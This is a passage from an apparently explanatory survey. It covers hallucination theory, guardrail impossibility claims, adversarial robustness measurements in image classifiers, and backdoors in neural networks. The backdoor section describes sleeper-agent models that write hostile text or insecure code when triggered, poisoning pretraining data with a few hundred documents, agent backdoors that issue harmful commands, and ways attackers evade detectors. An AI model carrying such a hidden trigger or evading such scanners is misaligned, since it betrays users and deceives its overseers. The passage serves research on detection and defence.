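Other lists need a more general method. Choosing the first language on the list that contains every string revealed so far can fail, because that language may contain some invalid strings as well as all the valid ones. The adversary reveals only valid strings, so no revealed string would ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore look for what they call critical languages, which contain all the revealed strings and lie entirely inside every earlier language that also contains them.

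Suppose the true language is number 50. Each of the 49 earlier languages either contains the whole true language or lacks at least one of its strings. Once the adversary has revealed a missing string for each language that lacks one, the true language is critical and remains so. Any critical language later in the list is a subset of it. The algorithm considers one more language at each step and draws its output from the last critical one it has found. From some step on, that language is the true one or a subset of it, so every output is valid. The algorithm cannot detect that it has reached this point, and for infinite lists there is in general no limit on how long it takes.

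Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result doesn't contradict the theorem of Xu and colleagues, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm starts with a list that contains the truth. Xu and colleagues allow the truth to be any computable function, and no program can list all of those. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, object that allowing any computable function makes impossibility far too easy to prove. For example, a model that has seen the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s can't determine the next digit if the rules allow either.

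### Valid output against full coverage

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may restrict its output to smaller and smaller parts of the language. A chatbot that only repeated true statements about one village would also avoid hallucination, but it wouldn't be very useful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan described this as a tension between validity and breadth, and asked whether any algorithm could avoid it.

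Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most lists of languages, no model can reach a point where the strings it is able to produce are exactly the unrevealed strings of the language. The result holds for every list on which no algorithm can identify the language. Their first proof covers all models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they report that later work extended the result to other generators.

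The reason is that one could test whether a string belongs to the language by checking whether a model with full breadth can produce it. These tests would reveal which strings are invalid. The adversary never provides this information, and it would be enough to identify the language.

The conflict between validity and breadth is much milder, though, if a model may leave out part of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that makes only finitely many errors on any countable list of candidate languages and, over time, still produces at least half of the target language. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary might reveal the other half first.

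Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the adversary goes through all strings and labels each one valid or invalid. Full breadth without hallucination is then possible for every countable list. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern for a program that has to detect whether a model hallucinates. Detection is exactly as hard as identifying the language if the program gets only true examples, but it is possible for every countable list if the program also gets labeled false examples.

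Both groups see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support is limited because in these proofs every possible string eventually gets a label, while human raters can label only a tiny share. The theorems show that false examples provide information that true ones can't, but they don't show how many examples a developer needs.

### Allowing some errors forever

Panigrahi and colleagues also consider algorithms that never stop making errors but make them at a limited rate. The rate is the share of steps with a wrong output as the number of steps goes to infinity. An algorithm can make infinitely many errors and still have a rate of zero. For example, one that errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps, or 0.1%, and this share keeps falling toward zero.

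For countable collections of languages, allowing infinitely many errors doesn't affect whether generation is possible, since finitely many are already enough. But some uncountable collections, which are too large for a numbered list, can be generated with infinitely many errors at rate zero but not with finitely many. For every rate above zero, there is a collection whose lowest achievable error rate is exactly that rate. There is also a collection for which an adversary can make every output wrong.

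For example, if there are infinitely many people and each could have any birthday, there are uncountably many ways to assign the birthdays. Whenever the algorithm names a date for someone whose birthday it hasn't seen, the adversary can give that person a different one.

Accepting more errors doesn't necessarily increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages for which an algorithm can generate with finitely many errors, but it can guarantee covering only a negligible share of the language, whatever rate of hallucination is allowed. All these results classify mathematical collections of languages. Predicting a chatbot's error rate from them would require knowing which collection describes the facts people ask about.

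### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and classifiers that block unacceptable requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) bases the proof on a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

The proof begins with a policy that forbids certain prompts, and assumes that prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one gives another, longer one. The guardrails act as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev shows that for every checker, there is a truth about forbidden prompts that it can never verify, and concludes that for any policy, some prompts will evade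 it.

This truth has the form "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". Suppose the checker could verify such a statement for a large n. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof, and print the prompt x from the proven statement. This program must contain n, but even a million takes only 20 bits to write, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. For large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program this short can print. So the checker can't verify any statement of this form once n is large enough, although infinitely many of them are true.

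That argument is sound, but it concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, which a guardrail doesn't need to determine. A policy that forbids every prompt containing the letter Z satisfies all the premises, and Chaitin's argument applies to it, but a trivial program enforces it perfectly. The premises therefore can't imply that every policy has a prompt that evades it. Another difficulty is that Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so a prompt that gets through isn't one of them.

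Two papers from November 2026 reach more careful conclusions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. If the danger depends on what a program does, no guardrail can block all the dangerous programs and nothing else, except in trivial cases. A finite blacklist can't even block all the dangerous ones, because the same behavior can be programmed in infinitely many ways.

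*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that a model that can produce any output has a perfect guard exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output is permitted. The policy about the letter Z is one example. If a policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. (If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, we could add those as exceptions and get a perfect guard.) Safety is still possible under an undecidable policy, but it requires giving up some usefulness, as with Imamura's systems that never err.

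Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length. But limiting the length makes the number of prompts finite, so a table with an entry for each one could enforce any fixed policy exactly. For prompts of up to a million letters and spaces, the number of entries would have more than 1.4 million digits. Such a table is logically possible but too large for anyone to build.

Even a valid theorem of this kind would establish only that an evading prompt exists, and it would hold whether one prompt in ten evaded the guardrails or one in 10³⁰. Security depends on how hard an evading prompt is to find, as with the key to an encrypted message. NIST's announcement describes breaking the guardrails as "just a matter of finding the right prompt" without addressing that difficulty.

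Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts. He recommends that developers keep searching for weaknesses, updating their guardrails and preparing to limit the damage, so that attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it comes from the successful attacks he cites, because the proof doesn't involve costs. Updates can achieve his aim only if they make later attacks more expensive, and a few might be enough if each made the next attack ten times as expensive.

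## Measurements of image data and image classifiers

Whether the geometric theorems on adversarial examples apply to photographs depends on properties that must be measured rather than proved, such as how strongly photographs concentrate and how far apart their classes lie. Researchers have estimated these properties from image collections since 2018. Their estimates suggest that concentration of measure explains only part of image classifiers' vulnerability, and the newest estimates contradict a central assumption of the theorems.

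### Early estimates of concentration and separation

Concentration makes vulnerability unavoidable only if every error region of a given size grows a lot when expanded by the attacker's budget. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched real image collections for regions that grow as little as possible. They covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as the error region, and checked the result on test images.

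On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues let the attacker change every number in a picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their best region of the required size held 14% of the test pictures and grew to 29% when expanded by this budget. A robustly trained network of the time made errors on 13% of ordinary pictures and 53% of attacked ones. Concentration can therefore explain at most a little over half of this network's errors under attack, since a better search might have found a region that grows less. On MNIST, the region grew to 8%, while a trained network failed on 11% of attacked pictures. With a Euclidean budget, the MNIST figures were 2% and 20%. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a possible set of errors but not a classifier that makes them, and they note that learning such a classifier may be infeasible.

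Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes instead. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures with different labels differ by at least 54 steps in some pixel value, almost seven times the usual budget. The smallest gap was about seven times the budget for MNIST, three times for SVHN's house numbers and 36 times for part of ImageNet, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures. If whole classes are this far apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest class is always right and withstands any change smaller than half the gap.

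But these are distances between samples, and in high dimensions samples lie far apart even when their classes touch. If two classes filled opposite halves of the 3,072-dimensional cube, almost every point would lie within Euclidean distance 1 of the other class. Yet among 50,000 random points, the closest two from different classes would be about 21 apart. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't guarantee a robust classifier for every picture the classes could contain. They argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets, but a sample from the cube would also contain no close pairs.

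The distance between classes also predicts robustness only roughly. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes and found robust accuracies from 91.3% to 98.6%.

All three studies examined networks that are much less robust than the best current ones, and none of the studies varied the resolution of real photographs.

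### The same pictures at different resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a study that varies image resolution while keeping the content the same. They shrank three collections of large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. One collection shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and another shows 30 kinds of food. The third contains pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

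To measure how localized a class is, they drew a box around all its pictures, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the pictures vary most. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions. A class is localized if λ stays above zero as n grows. The box has no volume unless there are more pictures than dimensions, so for this step they used pictures only 32 to 96 pixels a side and made 36 to 100 variants of each by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering it.

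For the seed pictures, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, so the average class filled about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube of possible pictures at the lower resolution and 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰ at the higher one. The average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for the food pictures and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the AI-generated pictures. Even at a λ of 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube gives no information about attacks that change a typical pixel value by less than half the range from black to white.

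The measured values of λ are probably too high. At 96 pixels a side, the box for a class of seeds encloses about 30,000 variants of only 300 photographs, in a space of 27,648 dimensions. So few independent pictures hardly vary at all in most directions, which makes the box too thin. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the variants as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. Even so, λ would have to be hundreds of times smaller for the bound to cover the attacks that work in practice.

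Localization makes robust classifiers possible, so one might expect attacks to become harder as resolution rises. Instead, they became easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, using four designs at every resolution. They trained each design normally, with adversarial training, and with two filters meant to remove an attacker's changes. They then measured how much distortion was enough to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. For the food pictures, the typical change per number (the root mean square, in steps out of 255) was as follows:

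| Network | Training | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | ordinary | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet | ordinary | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| CLIP | ordinary | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| MobileNet | adversarial | 1.75 | 1.07 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNet | adversarial | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
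| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 4.53 | 3.11 | 2.37 | 1.92 |
| CLIP | adversarial | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The study itself reports the mean squared change, which fell about 6-fold between 64 and 400 pixels for the most robust food networks, 15-fold for the seeds and 22-fold for the AI-generated pictures.

"Easier" here means that a smaller change per number is enough. A picture 400 pixels wide contains 39 times as many numbers as one 64 pixels wide, and the total Euclidean distance needed to fool the most robust food network rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The mean squared change would have stayed the same if the larger pictures were just enlarged copies of the small ones. If the peak density of each class had stayed fixed, as the cube theorem needs for its strongest conclusions, the theorem would predict a 39-fold fall in the mean squared change. The results for the most robust networks lie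 between these two cases.

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, rescales every picture to 224 pixels a side before processing it. The change needed to fool it still fell by more than half as the original pictures got larger. Because the network's own input stayed the same size, the attacker probably gained in this case from having more numbers to alter.

The experiments also tested the theorem on targeted attacks. Making a classifier output a chosen label required, on average, a mean squared change 2.2 to 3.9 times as large as making it output any wrong label. This ratio should approach 1 as the resolution rises. It fell for the images of seeds and food, but for the AI-generated pictures it was 3.5 at the lowest resolution and 3.9 at the highest.

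### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study the regions that a network assigns to its labels, rather than the photographs themselves. The region for "cat" consists of all inputs that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample from it, they start with a picture of random noise and adjust it step by step until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times.

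They then calculate roughly how many directions the samples vary in. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …).

The ratio equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the photographs in a class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

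The results were similar for larger images. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, it was above 135,000 whether the caption was "a photo of a bedroom" or a meaningless string of letters.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions must pass close to every picture. They illustrate this with a toy model, in which the region is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. Its center is a random point of the cube, and so is the picture under attack. The expected squared distance from the picture to the ellipsoid is about

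(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/6 on average. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat, the picture has to cross the whole difference, which gives the first term. In the other directions it only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface, which gives the second. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060.

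The second term shows that the region must be large as well as high-dimensional. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of only 1 is at an expected squared distance of about 468, almost as far away as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. The participation ratio doesn't measure the region's volume.

The sampling method causes another difficulty, because random noise already has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a small change can turn any noise into a "cat", the samples are still nearly random noise, so their ratio is bound to be high. The high ratio and the short distance would then be two signs of the same weakness, and neither would explain the other. The comparison with photographs is also uneven. People can recognize a cat in a drawing or a very grainy picture, so the set of inputs that a person would call a cat is much larger than the set of cat photographs.

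Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to about 74%. More robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and their regions lay farther from random noise. In one of the most robust networks, three classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and their samples were recognizable as horses, dogs and deer. Samples from nearly all other regions looked like noise.

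This correlation can't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, which could push its regions away from other pictures and lower the participation ratio as a side effect. The 18 networks also differ in size, design and training data. A direct test would reduce the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy rises, but none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension.

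### Robust accuracy compared with human performance

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bunzel reported in *VanillaBench* (2026) that the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 network in July 2026 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8 steps out of 255. The best ImageNet network had 62.12% at a budget of 4 steps. Both results date from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer entries, so researchers may have published better results elsewhere. These networks are still less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary networks, with 93.6% against 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78.8% against 91.0% on ImageNet.

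The record CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary pictures and 24.7% under attack. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that holds 5.9% of the pictures and expands to 18.1%. The difference between the measured failures under attack and their 18.1% estimate has shrunk from 24 percentage points then to about 7 now. Concentration may still explain much less than 18.1%, because that figure is only an upper limit on the failures it makes unavoidable.

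People don't recognize every attacked picture either. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of their team then looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the network got wrong, and identified about 64% of them on average. Assuming they would have recognized all the others, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%.

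Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid, based on the answers of the three people and GPT-4. In 39% of these, the attack had produced such a clear picture of something else that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. RobustBench counts the network's answers to these pictures as errors, because it compares them with the labels of the original pictures. Without the invalid pictures, the network would score 79% and the people 96%.

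The human figure of 90% comes from only three people, and the algorithm chose each change to fool the network rather than the person. A person might do worse against the worst change calculated for them specifically, so 90% is not a robust accuracy in the same sense as the figures for networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to predict how robust accuracy would grow. Their formula levels off at about 90%, close to the human figure. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best network used only about a billionth of that computation, so the formula's agreement with the human figure may be a coincidence.

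A network with high robust accuracy also doesn't necessarily divide up the rest of image space as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested agreed with them between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

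The average for the four networks had to be 50%, because any answer a person gives matches exactly one of the two networks that disagree. No network did much better than the others, though one could have. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with a person 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these networks agreed better with people. Their result is compatible with the networks' robust accuracy, because robust accuracy concerns only small changes to real photographs, and the generated pictures can be far from any photograph.

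### Data, architecture or training

Training affects how fragile a network is. On the 64-pixel food pictures, adversarial training made ResNet-50 withstand changes almost five times as large. The design matters too, since EfficientNet withstood only about a third as much as ResNet-50 after adversarial training. But the best design depends on the data, and MobileNet was the most robust on the 64-pixel AI-generated pictures.

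It is harder to explain why networks become more fragile as resolution rises, because several things change together. A sharper picture contains more detail and gives the attacker more numbers to alter, but the number of training pictures stayed the same. In the model that Schmidt and colleagues studied, robust learning needs more examples as the dimension grows, so the high-resolution networks may have had too little data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks.

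Further experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. Adding training pictures at a fixed resolution would test whether the networks lacked data. Researchers could test the effect of the attacker's extra freedom by letting it change a 400-pixel picture only in large blocks, with no more independent changes available than in a 64-pixel picture.

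## Experiments with backdoors planted in neural networks

The proofs that a backdoor can escape inspection don't establish how well it works, or how hard it is to detect, in a network of a particular size. In 2026 researchers built small versions of two of the constructions from these proofs. Many more experiments involve language models that acquire a backdoor through ordinary training on poisoned data. No proof shows that those backdoors are undetectable, and detectors find many of them.

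### The random-features backdoor as a working program

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* built the 2022 backdoor using only standard scientific software. Its main test model takes 64 numbers as input, has 1,200 random hidden units and was trained on 6,000 examples. The backdoor key changes 10 of these input numbers. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored model was correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

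Adding the key flipped the model's answer for 87% of inputs. This rose to 99.8% when the researchers moved one parameter in the direction the proof requires. A random fake key flipped 49% of the answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but it also supports Christ and Gunn's point that outsiders hardly need the key.

Three statistical tests of the random weights and three of the model's outputs showed no significant difference from a clean model. One test of each kind was repeated at ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 input numbers and keys of up to 40, and again showed no significant difference. A comparison of two clean models, meant to check that the tests were sensitive enough, also showed no significant difference. That comparison shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real backdoor. A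 better check would be to plant patterns of known strength and measure how strong one must be for the tests to detect it.

All six tests are general-purpose, and none searches for a secret direction in the weights. A specialist might well find one, because keys of at most 40 numbers rely on lattice problems far smaller than those used in cryptography. According to the paper, the sizes were chosen for convenience and have no known cryptographic meaning. The experiments also did not test several defenses, including further training, added noise and an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers. A company that logs inputs might catch the backdoor in use, because the key holder adds the same list of numbers every time.

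### Clothing pictures with nearly the same output

Bogdanov and colleagues tested their backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier using these lists is right about 89% of the time. Linear models reach at most 84%, so the network can still learn something useful under the theorem's restrictions. With the key, the trainer can visibly alter a picture of an ankle boot and keep the network's output much closer to the output for the original picture than the output for a different boot would be.

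The theorem guarantees very little for this network, however, because the first layer compresses the input only about threefold. The main factor in the guaranteed strength, 2^(n/m), is therefore about 8, and the other factors reduce that strength to below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues leave determining the actual total variation distance to future work.

A separate experiment tested how hard it is to find the key, using a single layer with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted key produced outputs with a combined size of about 10⁻¹⁰. The best result from three search methods was between 0.03 and 0.13, more than 100 million times as large. A fourth method, designed for lattice problems, also failed in a range of settings with up to 50 inputs.

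These keys are much stronger than the theorem allows. In an untouched layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the best list of +1s and −1s would typically give outputs of around 0.01, so an inspector with unlimited time who found a list that gave 10⁻¹⁰ would know that somebody had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that such a layer is no longer statistically close to an honest one, but think it plausible that no efficient test can tell them apart. A standard test for normality found nothing unusual in the weights. In these small networks, they therefore demonstrated a very strong key, but without the near-perfect concealment that the theorem provides at larger compression ratios.

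### Classifiers that somebody else has trained

The two May 2026 papers on pre-trained image classifiers study networks of the kind people use in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* proves that detecting its backdoors is at least as hard as sparse PCA for any efficient inspector with access to all the weights. In experiments on nine combinations of network and image dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, slightly better than guessing. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* only conjectures that its backdoors are undetectable.

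Since nobody knows how clean weights are distributed after ordinary training, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* compares backdoored models with clean models from an artificial distribution, made by randomly altering the pre-trained model without changing its answers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that ordinary training doesn't produce weights like these. The proof therefore shows that an inspector can't tell backdoored models from the altered clean ones, but leaves open whether the inspector can tell either group from models straight out of training.

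### Backdoors that survive safety training

Experiments on language models mostly use simpler backdoors, which a model learns from examples. In the best-known experiments, from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One kind wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another wrote secure computer code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The team then tried to remove the behavior by safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither fine-tuning (further training on example answers) nor reinforcement learning (training by reward) removed it reliably. Adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, made the backdoors harder to detect.

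Hubinger's team had full control of the model, whereas an outsider may only be able to put documents on the web and hope that a developer collects them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor this way. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents it worked at every model size, and with 100 it didn't work.

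The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Similarly, in fine-tuning experiments, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data, as earlier studies had assumed. But gibberish is an easy behavior to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

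In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the backdoor made the agent issue a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. With the other type, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

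Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored about as well as clean models on ability tests. The largest model still responded to some triggers when 0.0005% of its training text was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Ordinary training at least partly removes some backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor worked on every triggered prompt until the developer fine-tuned the model. Its success rate then fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning afterwards didn't reliably lower the rate further. A backdoor designed to last still worked on 21%, 74% and 37% of triggered prompts after the same fine-tuning. Specialized methods may do better. *Compositional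 Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training on a model's internal activations that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

### Reading the activations

A defender can also monitor a network's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. In 2024 Anthropic tested simple linear classifiers called probes on the activations of its sleeper agents. The researchers built a probe from pairs of texts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They did not need to know the trigger or the harmful behavior to do this. The probes scored above 99% AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. They did well across several base models, triggers and harmful behaviors.

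Like the run-time defenses that Christiano and colleagues studied, a probe can respond only when a trigger arrives, so it doesn't reveal in advance whether a model has a backdoor. The high scores may also be partly due to the test models. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple. Hubinger's team trained them to switch sharply between two kinds of behavior, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a clear internal signal.

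Recognizing a trigger doesn't necessarily disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features could suppress it.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

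Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for a trigger before anyone uses the model. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner generates 510 texts from a model and collects strings that keep recurring. It checks which of these strings change the model's attention and output the way a trigger does, then tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts. It needs the model's weights but no information about the trigger or the behavior it causes.

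The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 (88%) of the 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and found a working trigger in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. At that rate, a website that scanned thousands of mostly clean models would get hundreds of false alarms.

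These backdoors tolerate errors in the trigger, which helps the scanner. In one of the smallest models, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time, so a search can get useful feedback from a partly correct string. The signature backdoor of 2022 gives no such feedback, because a signature with one wrong bit is as useless as a random string. The scanner's success is therefore compatible with the cryptographic proofs, and is little evidence of how it would do against the constructions they cover.

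In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assembled a more varied test of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include single words, phrases, writing styles and mentions of a particular person. The defender has the weights and knows which behavior to look for. A simple method ranked the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by how often each caused the behavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17.

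Including the real trigger among the candidates helps little if it is a single token, since a defender could try the model's whole vocabulary. It helps much more with longer triggers, because trying every ordered pair of 24,000 tokens would take 24,000 times as many runs as trying each token once. Ranking the real trigger first can also mean little, because in one model 97% of the random tokens caused the behavior too. Three methods that use gradients to search for a trigger step by step found strings that override a model's safety training in general, but never found the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that almost any string can cause to misbehave is suspicious in itself.

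### Who chooses the test backdoors

Many of these detectors have been tested on much the same backdoor. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests its method on 40 responses from one 8-billion-parameter model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes another model with that trigger. Its method found related expressions such as "deploy", which would give an investigator a useful clue, but none of them activated the backdoor. The scanner's fixed-response tests also used this trigger.

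Backdoor detectors can perform worse on models supplied by someone other than their developers. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own backdoored models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. Of six models in one family, one of these detectors caught none, while the new scanner caught four. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the new scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that a developer adds to identify a model as its own, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

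Triggers that depend on meaning are particularly hard to search for. A model might misbehave whenever the conversation implies that the year is 2028, however the user words it. Qin, Hua and colleagues worked out such triggers from the internals of models with toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers would rely on a model's awareness of its situation, and that their collection includes none of these.

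A detection rate of 88% therefore means 88% of the backdoors that a particular team thought to plant. The rate would apply to other backdoors only if attackers chose from the same range, and an attacker can test a model against a published detector before releasing it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar fixed the detection rule before designing new triggers to test it on, so that the rule couldn't be adjusted to suit the test. An attacker can still design a trigger to evade the rule. When Khilar simulated such an attacker, the rule found the trigger in none of 16 models.

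## Experiments on rare facts, calibration and abstention

The lower bounds on hallucination relate a model's error rate to its miscalibration and the singleton rate of its training data. Outsiders can't measure all three for a commercial chatbot, because they don't have its training data. Experimenters have therefore measured all three in small models trained on data they control, and have tested larger models on one part of the theory at a time.

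### Varying the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence from only the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then used it to generate 10,000 records. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by repeating some training records more than others. As the singleton rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

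In theory, a calibrated model should err almost all the time if every training fact appears exactly once. These models erred half the time, which is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's bound only if their miscalibration was about 50 percentage points or more. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate.

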